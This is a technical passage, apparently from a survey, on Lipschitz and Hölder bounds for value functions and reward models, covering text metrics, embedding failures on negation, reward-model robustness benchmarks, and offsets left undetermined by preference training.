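Maran and colleagues argue that γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1 is a very demanding condition. A small γ would satisfy it, but practitioners usually choose γ close to 1. Having L_p < 1 would help, but then any two runs with the same actions would converge exponentially. A tiny L_π would mean that the policy barely reacts to the state, and even this isn't enough, as the one-action example shows. At γ = 0.99 and L_p = 1, the condition requires L_π to be below about 0.0101.

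Rachelson and Lagoudakis had already noted that Q may still be Lipschitz when the condition fails. They also suggested using local constants, because a policy with a finite set of actions often chooses the same action throughout a large region, where L_π = 0 and the condition reduces to γL_p < 1. Local constants don't help when two runs end up on opposite sides of a point where the policy switches actions. Rachelson and Lagoudakis used L_Q to find the radius around a state within which the best action stays best, which equals that action's advantage over the second-best action divided by 2L_Q. In their pendulum experiment, they assumed a pessimistic value for the constant part of this formula instead of computing it.

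Other evidence suggests that reliance on worst cases is not the only reason the condition fails. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) replaces the worst-case rate for each step with the Lyapunov exponent λ, the long-run exponential rate at which nearby runs separate. Its smoothness guarantee weakens once λ exceeds −log γ. At γ = 0.99, this happens when the separation grows by only about 1% per step. In one of its examples, the total cost fluctuates violently as a single policy parameter varies over a very small interval. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) extends the analysis to value functions and describes λ as typically positive in many continuous-control environments. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) also finds that Q is not Lipschitz in many typical domains and proposes a coarser definition of smoothness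 for them.

### Hölder continuity and the guarantee it gives

Although V has an infinite slope in the one-action example, it has no jump. Maran and colleagues show that this holds for every task with Lipschitz components and bounded states and actions, because V and Q are always Hölder continuous. A function f is Hölder continuous with exponent α, between 0 and 1, and constant C if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C·d(x, x′)^α, for all x and x′.

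An exponent of 1 gives Lipschitz continuity. A smaller exponent allows infinite slopes, like that of √x at 0.

The result depends on the fact that differences can't grow forever in a bounded space. Let Λ = L_p(1 + L_π), and let D be the largest possible distance between two state-action pairs. After k steps, an initial difference of δ has grown to at most Λ^k·δ, but also to at most D. The smaller of these two numbers never exceeds (Λ^k·δ)^α·D^(1−α). Multiplying by L_r and γ^k and adding up the steps gives a series that converges if γΛ^α < 1, and so

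|Q(s, a) − Q(s̃, ã)| ≤ C·δ^α, with C = L_r·D^(1−α) / (1 − γΛ^α).

If Λ > 1, the bound holds for every exponent α ≤ 1 below the critical value −log γ / log Λ. In the one-action example with γ = 0.9, the formula gives a critical exponent of about 0.754, although the paper prints 0.72. Choosing α = 0.5 gives C ≈ 41, so V can change by at most 4.1 between the states 0 and 0.01. The true change is 0.91, so the bound is loose, but it is still informative because V ranges from −10 to 10.

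The corresponding shift guarantee for a score with these constants is

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ C·W1(P, Q)^α.

The proof uses a coupling, as before, and then Jensen's inequality, which bounds the average of d^α by the α-th power of the average of d. If α = 0.5, the shift must become 100 times smaller to make the permitted change ten times smaller. At γ = 0.99 and Λ = 1.1, the critical exponent is about 0.105, and the same reduction would require a shift about three billion times smaller. For a change of policy, Maran and colleagues prove a bound of the same type and show that no exponent above the critical value is possible in general. Using either bound still requires L_r, L_p and L_π, which are usually unknown.

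### Adding noise to the actions

Their other remedy is to add random noise to each action before the agent carries it out. The expected total then depends on an average of Q over nearby actions, and such an average is smooth even if Q is not, just as a random policy smoothed a pass/fail reward. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the difference in expected total between the noisy versions of two policies is at most

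Q_max/(σ(1 − γ)) · E[W1(π(·|s), π′(·|s))],

where Q_max is the largest absolute value of Q. The distance is between the policies without noise, and the average is over states that the first noisy policy visits. Neither the environment nor the policies need to be Lipschitz.

The coefficient can still be large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, Q_max is at most 10, so σ = 0.3 gives a coefficient of up to 333. Totals lie between −10 and 10, so they can differ by at most 20, and a bound with a coefficient of 333 exceeds that once the policies differ by more than 0.06 on average. More noise lowers the coefficient but adds a bias, since the bound applies to the difference between two noisy policies and doesn't limit how much worse they are than the originals.

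Maran and colleagues measured this loss on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. They added noise to the actions of policies trained with three algorithms. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.3, where actions ranged from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for the other tasks. Performance did not drop significantly in at least seven of the nine combinations of task and algorithm. This is encouraging for control tasks like these, where a later action can correct an earlier error. Performance could drop much more in a task where one wrong action is irreversible.

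Adding noise to the actions also does little to reduce how much V changes when the starting state shifts, if the steepness comes from the environment alone. In the one-action example, noise cannot change the action, so V keeps its infinite slope. A later section considers smoothing the inputs themselves as a way to certify a score.

### Growth over a sequence of tokens

A language model's response is itself a multi-step task. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends it. Usually there is no discounting, and the reward model scores only the finished text. Suppose that appending the same token to two texts doesn't increase the distance between them, and that appending different tokens adds at most the distance between those tokens. Then L_p^s = L_p^a = 1, and each step backwards from the end multiplies the constant by at most 1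 + L_π. If the reward has constant L_R on finished texts, the expected reward after T tokens, as a function of the prompt, has a constant of at most

(1 + L_π)^T · L_R.

With L_π = 0.1, this factor is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, for a response of 10 tokens. It grows to about 13,800 for 100 tokens and about 2.5 × 10^41 for 1,000 tokens. To keep the factor below 10 over 100 tokens, L_π would have to be below about 0.023.

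The calculation assumes that the same L_π holds for every possible text, including those where two tokens are nearly tied and the temperature is low. It also assumes that every token amplifies the difference by the full 10%, and that the effects never cancel. The factor of 13,800 is therefore an upper limit and not a prediction of what a language model does.

This limit is far too high for a simple metric that meets the assumptions, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Under this metric, two different tokens are a distance of 1 apart, and L_π = 0.1 means that each difference in the text so far adds at most 0.1 to the probability that the next tokens differ. If two prompts differ in one token, the expected number of differences can grow by up to 10% per step at first. But a probability can't exceed 1, so once there are 10 differences, each step adds at most one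 more. After 100 tokens the expected number is at most 86, so the factor is 86 instead of 13,800. If the reward is the fraction of 100 tokens that meet some requirement, L_R is 0.01. The recursion then gives an upper limit of 138 on the change in score, while the capped calculation gives 0.86, just inside the score's range of 1.

Total variation gives a bound that grows only linearly with response length. We can generate the two responses together so that their tokens agree as often as possible. While they agree, the two texts differ only in their prompts, which are a distance d apart, and the next tokens differ with probability at most 0.1d. Over 100 tokens, the responses differ with probability at most 10d. If R is again the range of rewards for one prompt, the score's Lipschitz constant is at most L_x + 10R.

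This is useful only if the metric allows two prompts to be much less than 0.1 apart. When the distance counts differing tokens, any two different prompts are at least 1 apart, so the constant can't exceed the score's full range for any model. *Partial Action Replacement* (2025) derives the corresponding constant for the optimal Q in a task with rewards between −1 and 1, under a metric that places all distinct state-action pairs at distance 1. The constant is 2/(1 − γ), or 200 at γ = 0.99, which is the largest possible range of Q.

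## Distances between texts

A gradient describes how a score responds to arbitrarily small changes in its input, but a text can't change by less than one character. A reward model therefore has no Lipschitz constant as a function of text until someone chooses a metric, and the constant is different under each metric. Two options are the token-counting and all-or-nothing metrics at the end of the last section. Other metrics compare vectors that a neural network computes from the texts.

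### Why every score has a constant

A language model accepts texts up to some maximum length, written in a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so the set of possible texts is finite. It is also enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Let d_min be the smallest distance between any two different texts, and let R be the range of a score f, the difference between its highest and lowest values. Then for every pair of different texts,

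|f(x) − f(x′)| / d(x, x′) ≤ R / d_min,

because the numerator is at most R and the denominator is at least d_min. So every function on a finite set is Lipschitz, with a constant of at most R/d_min. This includes a score that gives each text a random number. The fact that a reward model has a Lipschitz constant on text therefore tells us nothing about it. Only the size of the constant matters, compared with the distances between texts.

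The value R/d_min is too large to be of use. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, prove that on a finite set

d_min·TV(P, Q) ≤ W1(P, Q) ≤ d_max·TV(P, Q),

where TV is total variation distance and d_max is the largest distance between two texts. In any coupling, a pair of different texts is at least d_min and at most d_max apart, and a pair of identical texts is at distance 0. The average distance therefore lies between d_min and d_max times the probability that the two texts differ, and the smallest such probability over all couplings is the total variation distance. With L = R/d_min, the left-hand inequality gives L·W1 ≥ R·TV.

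The all-or-nothing metric reaches R·TV exactly. As with responses earlier, its steepest slope is R and W1 equals total variation, which *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) also notes, so the shift guarantee becomes

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ R·TV(P, Q).

This bound requires knowing only the score's range, but it treats every change to the text as large, even an extra comma. Users rarely type a test prompt word for word, so the bound will usually be close to R.

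Any other metric is worth using only if it gives a smaller bound than R·TV. If f has Lipschitz constant L under that metric, the bound L·W1 is at least L·d_min·TV, so it improves on R·TV by at most a factor of R/(L·d_min). For a useful metric, L must therefore be much smaller than R/d_min, which requires the closest texts to have similar scores.

### Edit distance

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. The edits can be to characters, words or tokens. Unlike a count of differing positions, the distance works for texts of different lengths. Luo and colleagues describe it as a principled basis for discussing Lipschitz continuity in language models.

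Typos and single changed words are small changes under this metric. Adding "not" is also a small change, even though it can reverse a text's meaning, and a faithful paraphrase may be far from the original. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured the overlap between two instructions as the number of tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. Overlap averaged about 0.72 between an instruction and its reversal, but only about 0.06 between an instruction and a complete rewrite that kept its meaning. Frias attributes this to people negating a sentence by adding or swapping a word or two, but restating it by replacing most of the words.

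A good reward model should therefore have a large Lipschitz constant in edit distance. Suppose adding "not" to one response takes its reward from the top of the range to the bottom. If we count edits in tokens, then L = R and d_min = 1, so the factor R/(L·d_min) is 1. For this score, edit distance can't give a better guarantee than the all-or-nothing metric under any shift. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, instead train classifiers to have small Lipschitz constants in edit distance, which a later section discusses.

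### Distances between embeddings

A language model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. We can use these vectors to give some edits less weight than others. The ERP distance, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues use inside their classifiers, counts a replacement as the distance between the two embeddings and an insertion or deletion as the length of the token's embedding. It equals edit distance if each token's embedding has a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, and a vector's length is its largest coordinate in absolute value.

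Under ERP distance, swapping a word for one with a similar embedding is a small change. This helps with some synonyms but not with opposites, because embedding methods learn from the words that surround a word, and opposites often have the same surroundings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason that embeddings are insensitive to negation and antonyms. Adding "not" moves a text by only the length of one vector, however much it changes the meaning, and a paraphrase that reorders a sentence still needs many edits.

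A text encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector, can place a paraphrase close to the original even if the two share no words. Developers usually compare these vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. If we scale each vector to length 1, the straight-line distance between them is √(2(1 − cosine)), which ranges from 0 to 2.

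These distances often fail to reflect negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders put the negation closer, and the ninth gave a tie. Across a larger set of sentences, the negation was closer than the paired sentence in about 52% of cases where people had rated the pair roughly similar, but the paired sentence was closer in about 77% of cases where they had rated the pair very similar.

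Frias found the same problem in deployed software that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", with a similarity of 0.9608. That corresponds to a distance of 0.28, so a score that falls by 1 between the two instructions has a slope of about 3.6.

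Embeddings do contain some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best encoders put the paraphrase closer in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The test sets had only ten pairs of each kind per task, but the results suggest that wording accounts for much of the distance and hides a real difference in meaning.

Retraining the encoder can also change the metric. Truong and colleagues started from an encoder that gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After they trained it on negated and hedged sentences, the similarities were 0.39 and 0.85. Its average score on 56 general datasets fell from 58.8 to 57.1, and its retrieval score fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

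An encoder can also give two texts the same vector. If their scores differ, the slope between them has a denominator of zero and no finite L exists. An encoder that reads only the first 512 tokens gives the same vector to any two texts that differ only after that point. The internal states of the language models behind most reward models are less prone to such collisions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard decoder-only transformer gives different prompts different final-token states with probability 1 over its random initial weights, and that training preserves this. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. Collisions are still possible if two tokens have identical embeddings or if a developer rounds the model's numbers to save memory. The theorem ensures only that d_min is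 above zero, and a tiny d_min still allows an enormous constant.

### Three texts under two metrics

Take three instructions about a patient with chest pain:

- A: "Withhold the study drug"
- B: "Administer the study drug"
- C: "Give no trial medication"

Texts A and B are one word edit apart, and C is four edits from each. An idealised meaning distance puts A and C 0.1 apart and B at distance 1 from both. Over these three texts, a safety score that gives A 1, C 0.9 and B 0 has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under both metrics. A second score checks terminology, giving 1 to a text that contains "study drug" and 0 to any other. It gives A and B the same score and C a different one, so its constant is 0.25 under word edits but 10 under the meaning distance, because A and C are only 0.1 apart.

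Now suppose every test input is A. In use, every input is C in one case and B in the other. The table gives L × W1 for each metric.

| Score and shift | Actual change | Word edits | Meaning distance | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, A to C | 0.1 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Terminology, A to B | 0 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Both scores have a range of 1, so the bounds of 4 and 10 rule out no possible change. The meaning distance gives an exact bound for the safety score but a useless one for the terminology score. The word-edit distance gives a better bound for the terminology score, but a useless one for the safety score when a text is reworded.

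Changing the units has no such effect, as we saw with the response metric. Multiplying a metric by c divides L by c and multiplies W1 by c, so L·W1 stays the same. A small Lipschitz constant is therefore not evidence of a smooth score unless we also know how far apart texts typically are.

The best distance between two texts for a given score f is |f(x) − f(x′)|, which makes L = 1. Under any other metric with constant L, L·d(x, x′) is at least this difference for every pair, so L·W1 can't be smaller than the bound from the score's own distance. This distance isn't strictly a metric, since two different texts with equal scores are at distance zero, but the coupling proof still works. It is also impractical, because measuring the shift would require the scores of the new texts, and with those the developer could compute the new average directly. Since the best distance depends on f, no metric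 on text suits every score. A good metric for a particular score puts texts close together when their scores are similar.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) makes a similar point about robots that learn rewards from demonstrations. If a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, a measure of visual similarity may match the paintbrush with a dish scrubber, and one of verbal similarity may match it with a toothbrush. Modelling clay is a better match if the purpose is to pack art supplies, but not if it is to set aside painting supplies. The method uses a language model to infer the purpose of the demonstrations, and uses that purpose to match new objects with familiar ones. It outperformed visual and verbal similarity on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects. This shows that the choice of neighbours affects how well a learned reward carries over to new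 inputs, although the method doesn't produce a Lipschitz constant.

### Embeddings that no text produces

After the embedding step, a language model is a function of vectors, so it has gradients and an ordinary Lipschitz constant. But only finitely many vectors are token embeddings, so a constant computed over all vectors in a region also covers inputs that correspond to no real text. It is a valid upper bound on the constant over real texts under the same distance, but possibly a very loose one. As with the on-support constant, steep slopes at inputs that never occur do not affect the average score.

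Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings 0, 1 and 2, and the score of a one-token text with embedding t is 0.1t + 0.1·sin(2πt). The sine is zero at all three tokens, so their scores are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the Lipschitz constant over real texts is 0.1. The gradient at each token is about 0.73, its maximum anywhere and about seven times that constant. In the earlier number-line example, the gradients at real texts were all zero and so were too small. Real texts are only a sample of the embedding space, so the largest gradient at real texts is a lower bound on the continuous constant, but it can be larger or smaller than the constant over texts.

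The mismatch can be so large that a continuous method proves nothing. One common way to verify a network is to put a box around its input, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, and calculate the range of outputs the box allows. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider a box that must contain every text that differs from the original in a few tokens. Any token may replace any other at any position, so each position needs limits wide enough for the whole vocabulary. The box then contains every text of the same length, because it can't limit how many positions change at once. Earlier methods avoided this by allowing only replacements from short lists of synonyms.

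Regions around whole-text embeddings have a related problem, which *NLP Verification* (2024) calls the embedding gap. A proof that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a region containing paraphrases of one sentence can be correct and still certify wrong answers, because the encoder may also have placed sentences with the opposite meaning there. The paper adds that it is hard to tell which sentences a region contains, because the embedding function isn't invertible. Nikolaou and colleagues can recover a prompt exactly from a language model's internal states at every position, but their method starts from states that a real prompt produced. It doesn't list the texts in a region, where most points correspond to no text.

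### Reward models and changes that preserve meaning

If a metric puts paraphrases close together, a reward model can have a small Lipschitz constant only if it gives them similar scores. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested how ten reward models respond to such changes. They applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. The transformations were intended to preserve the meaning, or at least the ranking of the two responses. Some used fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitated ordinary variation with paraphrases, typos and repeated translation. The rest were specific to code, mathematics or safety. All ten models were among the leaders on RewardBench in December 2024. Seven output a score, and three compare two responses in words.

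The measure was ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model prefers the better response. Adding ten quotation marks to each side of the prompt and response changed it by at most four percentage points. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters from 83% to 68%. An 8-billion-parameter model fell from 90% to 51% when look-alike characters from other alphabets replaced some letters, a change that a human reader can't see. In the mathematics problems, the correct answer had always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping these formats lowered another model's accuracy from 95% to 73%. The largest drop, from 96% to 10%, came from adding the comment "bad" to each line of the correct code and "good" to each line of the incorrect code. But typos raised one model's accuracy by four to six points.

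Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a response y with human score s and an automatic paraphrase ỹ, they minimised the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α·(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))², with α = 10.

On ordinary chat, the transformations lowered this model's accuracy by 7.9 points on average, compared with 15.3 for standard training and 12.2 for a model that used the paraphrases only as extra data. The benefit extended to transformations not in the training data. Compared with standard training, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.5% on the original chat examples but rose from 78.3% to 82.6% on the transformed ones. Accuracy on transformed examples also rose for harder chat and reasoning, but fell from 75.3% to 73.1% for safety.

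The extra term penalises the difference in reward between two texts that should be close, which is the numerator of a slope. It penalises the average difference over the training pairs, whereas a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst pair. Training also should not make the reward flat in every direction, since a small change to a fact may deserve a large change in score. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to be sensitive to differences in quality and insensitive to irrelevant ones. They use pairs in which one response is better in a specific respect, such as accuracy, and pairs that should tie because neither response answers the question. Their model was more robust on reWordBench than their baselines.

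We can't convert these drops in accuracy into Lipschitz constants, because a ranking depends only on which reward is higher. Rewards of 0.52 and 0.50 can switch order if each changes by just over 0.01, while rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 can both fall by 0.4 and keep their order. Multiplying all rewards by ten also preserves every ranking but makes the constant ten times larger. A reversal does give a lower bound on the constant. If the better response's reward was higher by m, at least one of the two rewards must have changed by m/2 or more. If the transformation moved each input by at most D, the constant is therefore at least m/(2D). But accuracy figures don't include m, and D depends on the metric.

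Wu and colleagues chose rankings because few transformations preserve meaning and quality exactly. For instance, a response in quotation marks may deserve a slightly lower score, but putting both responses in quotation marks should not change their ranking. They also report that some transformations changed the rewards drastically while having little effect on accuracy. Their experiments show that reward models can be steep between texts that people consider equivalent, but do not measure how steep. Because Wu and colleagues scored fixed responses, whereas a policy may answer a reworded prompt differently, the experiments provide evidence about L_x and L_y but not directly about the constant of g_π.

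## What preference training leaves undetermined in a reward model

The reWordBench experiments measured rankings, and most reward models also learn from rankings. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the network until its scores agree with their choices. At best, this determines the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. It doesn't determine how rewards compare across prompts, and it may not determine the unit of reward. The Lipschitz constant of g_π depends on both.

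### The loss and its free offset

The usual training method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is again the sigmoid. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the recorded comparisons, where y_w is the response that the person chose and y_l is the other one.

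Adding a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to every reward shifts both rewards in a pair by the same amount, so their difference, and therefore the loss, stays the same for any function c. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls this a well-known under-specification and treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

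Adding c(x) to the reward changes the policy-averaged score to g_π(x) + c(x). If c = −g_π, the score is zero at every prompt and its Lipschitz constant is 0, while a steep enough c makes the constant as large as we like. No amount of preference data can therefore put an upper limit or a positive lower limit on Lip(g_π). The data do put a lower limit on L_x, because if the reward gap between two responses changes with the prompt at rate s, at least one of their rewards must change at a rate of s/2 or more. They put no upper limit on L_x. L_y doesn't depend on c, because c cancels when we compare responses to the same prompt.

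For example, let each prompt be a number x, with test prompts spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let each prompt have one good and one bad response. Reward model A gives the good response 1 and the bad one 0, while reward model B gives them 1 + 20x and 20x. Both models predict that 73% of people prefer the good response, so they have the same loss and rank every pair alike. If a policy gives the good response 80% of the time at every prompt, its average score is 0.8 under A and 0.8 + 20x under B, so the Lipschitz constants are 0 and 20. Increasing every prompt by 0.05 raises the average score under B by 1 without any change in the policy. Switching from always giving bad responses to always giving good ones would raise it by the same amount.

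Trained reward models have offsets between prompts that human ratings don't share. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored responses whose average human rating hardly differed from prompt to prompt, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores. When they split the single-turn prompts by length, all 17 released models gave responses to the longer half a lower average score, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. For ten of the models, the drop was clearly larger than the drop in human ratings. With such a model, a shift towards longer prompts would look like a loss of quality.

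In practice, though, the offset isn't arbitrary. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five language models. For one reward model, a linear function of a prompt's embedding explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average reward on new prompts. They point out that Bradley–Terry training doesn't identify this average, so its regularity must come from somewhere else. They suggest that a single scale may be the easiest solution for a pretrained network to learn when it is trained on many prompts with few responses to each. This regularity is encouraging, but the fit leaves about half of the variance unexplained and doesn't limit how steep the unexplained part is.

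### Which uses of the score the offset affects

The offset does not change the ranking of responses to a given prompt, and it cancels when a developer compares two policies on the same prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards that differ only by this offset have the same optimal policy in the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which penalises departures from a starting model. The earlier guarantee for a change of policy also still holds, because it uses only L_y.

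Comparisons between different sets of prompts do depend on the offset, including the guarantee for a shift in prompts. The effect of any fixed threshold also depends on it. Suppose a developer releases every response with a reward above 0.5. Under model A, this rule releases the good responses and blocks the bad ones. Under model B, it also releases the bad response to every prompt above 0.025.

Offsets also cause trouble when a developer combines several reward models, for instance by taking the lowest of their scores. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that the minimum is meaningless if each model has its own c(x), and adds a small penalty on (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))² to the loss. Because the original loss does not depend on c, even a small penalty can determine it, by favouring the offset that makes the training responses to each prompt average zero. This offset is a convention and does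 not measure how good the responses are, so the policy that wrote them scores near zero on every prompt, including those it handles badly.

Ratings of individual responses do contain information about the offset. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same networks on human ratings in three ways: with each prompt's true average rating, with the averages shuffled among prompts, and with no target for the average. They then kept the highest-scoring 30% of all responses to 1,123 new prompts. For the larger network, the kept responses had an average human rating of 3.35 out of 4 with the true averages, and about 3.23 with shuffled averages or no target. Yet the version with no target was slightly better than the other two at ranking responses to a single prompt, at 76.1% against 75.3% for the version with true averages. A benchmark that tests only such rankings can't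 show whether the offset is right.

### Subtracting a reference policy's score

We can also remove the offset after training. Choose a reference policy π₀ and subtract its average score on the same prompt:

a(x) = g_π(x) − g_{π₀}(x).

Both terms contain c(x), so it cancels. Let G_x be the fastest rate at which the gap between the rewards of two fixed responses changes with the prompt. The same argument that bounded Lip(g_π) now gives

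Lip(a) ≤ G_x + L_y·(L_π + L_{π₀}).

The right-hand side does not depend on c, but it now includes the reference policy's own sensitivity. In the temperature example, a policy that always gave the better response would have a flat score. Centring that score on the policy with temperature 0.1 raises its Lipschitz constant to 50, entirely because of the reference policy.

A reference that gives the same stock reply to every prompt has L_{π₀} = 0. But Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a stock reply's score poorly predicted the average score of real responses, with correlations across prompts ranging from −0.30 to 0.40 for the six reward models. Subtracting the stock reply's score would therefore leave most of the variation between prompts.

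Any other reference needs sampling, which adds noise. If rewards for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 12 sampled responses has a standard error of about 0.29. The errors at two prompts are independent, so their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.41. If the prompts are 0.1 apart, this noise produces slopes of around 4, even if the true centred score is flat. The noise mostly cancels in an average over hundreds of prompts.

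Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested centring on a pool of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, again keeping the top 30%. The original scores selected responses with an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the mean score of 12 reference responses lowered the average rating for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Since centring preserves the ranking within each prompt, the loss must come from removing the offset, which contained real information about which prompts had good responses. The size of the loss also depended on the reference. For one reward model, it was 0.35 with six responses from a Qwen model, 0.25 with six from a Llama model and 0.21 with six from a Phi model. When the reference was other rated responses to the same prompt, the loss was 0.19 to 0.30 with one response and 0.14 to 0.21 with three, which suggests that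 noise caused part of the loss.

The centred score measures only how much better a policy does than the reference. If users bring harder prompts and both policies fail on them, the score may not change at all. A guarantee for it would then hold even though the responses had become much worse.

### Why training can inflate the scale

If the network already ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its rewards by a number above 1 widens every gap and lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) gives the loss for a correctly ranked pair as 0.313 when the gap is 1 and 0.049 when it is 3. Tripling the rewards to get this lower loss also triples L_x, L_y and Lip(g_π).

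Mistakes limit this growth, because a wrongly ranked pair adds 1.313 to the loss at a gap of 1 and 3.049 at a gap of 3. If every gap has the same size k and the network ranks a share p of the pairs correctly, the loss is lowest at k = log(p/(1 − p)). This is 2.2 for an accuracy of 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. The scale therefore depends on how closely the network fits its training data, and a large network can fit almost any set of pairs that have one label each. The growth slows because the slope of the loss at a gap of k is 1/(1 + e^k), so under plain gradient descent each further unit takes nearly three times as many steps as the one before. A developer can stop the growth by ending training early or penalising large weights, but then the stopping time or the penalty determines L.

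Disagreement between people can determine the scale of the rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 73% of people prefer y₁, the gap between the two rewards must be about 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones, because the frequency of mistakes depends on the size of the gap, while perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order. The result assumes unlimited data and people whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

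Near-certain preferences reveal little about the size of a reward gap. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers two models that give the same preference probabilities of 0.9801 and 0.9999, which correspond to reward gaps of 3.9 and 9.2. To tell the models apart, a developer would need enough labels to distinguish a dissent rate of about 2 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing responses with fairly similar rewards, where this problem is much smaller.

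### Measuring L against the spread of rewards

Because the unit of reward is partly an accident of training, a constant of 20 means nothing until we know what counts as a large difference in reward. One solution is to choose a spread S for the rewards and a tolerance τ, the largest acceptable change in the average as a fraction of S. The shift guarantee then keeps the average within the tolerance if

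W1(P, Q) ≤ τ·S/L.

Multiplying all rewards by k multiplies both S and L by k, so the permitted shift stays the same.

One candidate for S is the range of the reward. In a post on the forum LessWrong about errors in learned rewards, Lukas divides each error by the range of the true reward, but a single extreme value can set the range of a learned reward. The standard deviation over all prompts and responses is less sensitive to extreme values, but it includes the offset. Under model B it is about 5.8, so L/S is about 3.5. If the offset were 200x instead of 20x, L/S would still be about 3.5, because L and S would both grow about tenfold. The standard deviation within a prompt seems the better choice, because it is 0.4 in both cases and L/S therefore rises from 50 to 500 with the steeper offset. With a tolerance of half this standard deviation, the guarantee for model B covers shifts of up to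 W1 = 0.5 × 0.4/20 = 0.01.

No choice of S can correct rewards that have the right order but the wrong proportions. Passing a reward through a sigmoid, for instance, preserves the order but flattens some regions more than others. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons never determine the reward's scale. In some tasks, the comparisons also fit every order-preserving transformation of the reward that keeps zero at zero.

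### Rewards that agree on the best policy

Skalse and colleagues count such ambiguity as harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Rewards that fit the same data usually agree on the best response to a prompt, but they can have different Lipschitz constants.

In tasks with many steps, the counterpart of c(x) is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so shaping changes the value function from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s) but does not change the optimal policies. If Φ = V, the new value function is zero everywhere, however steep V was. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of whole runs force Φ to be the same at all starting states, provided that people also compare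 runs with different starting states. For a language model, the prompt is the starting state and people compare only responses to the same prompt, so Φ can differ between prompts.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines a distance between rewards, called EPIC, that ignores shaping and scale. EPIC first puts each reward into a standard form, which in a one-step task (γ = 0) means subtracting the average reward of actions drawn at random. This is reference centring with a policy that ignores the prompt. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance. A reward can be very close to a smooth one in EPIC distance without being smooth itself. For example, models A and B are at distance 0, although their policy-averaged scores have Lipschitz constants of 0 and 20.

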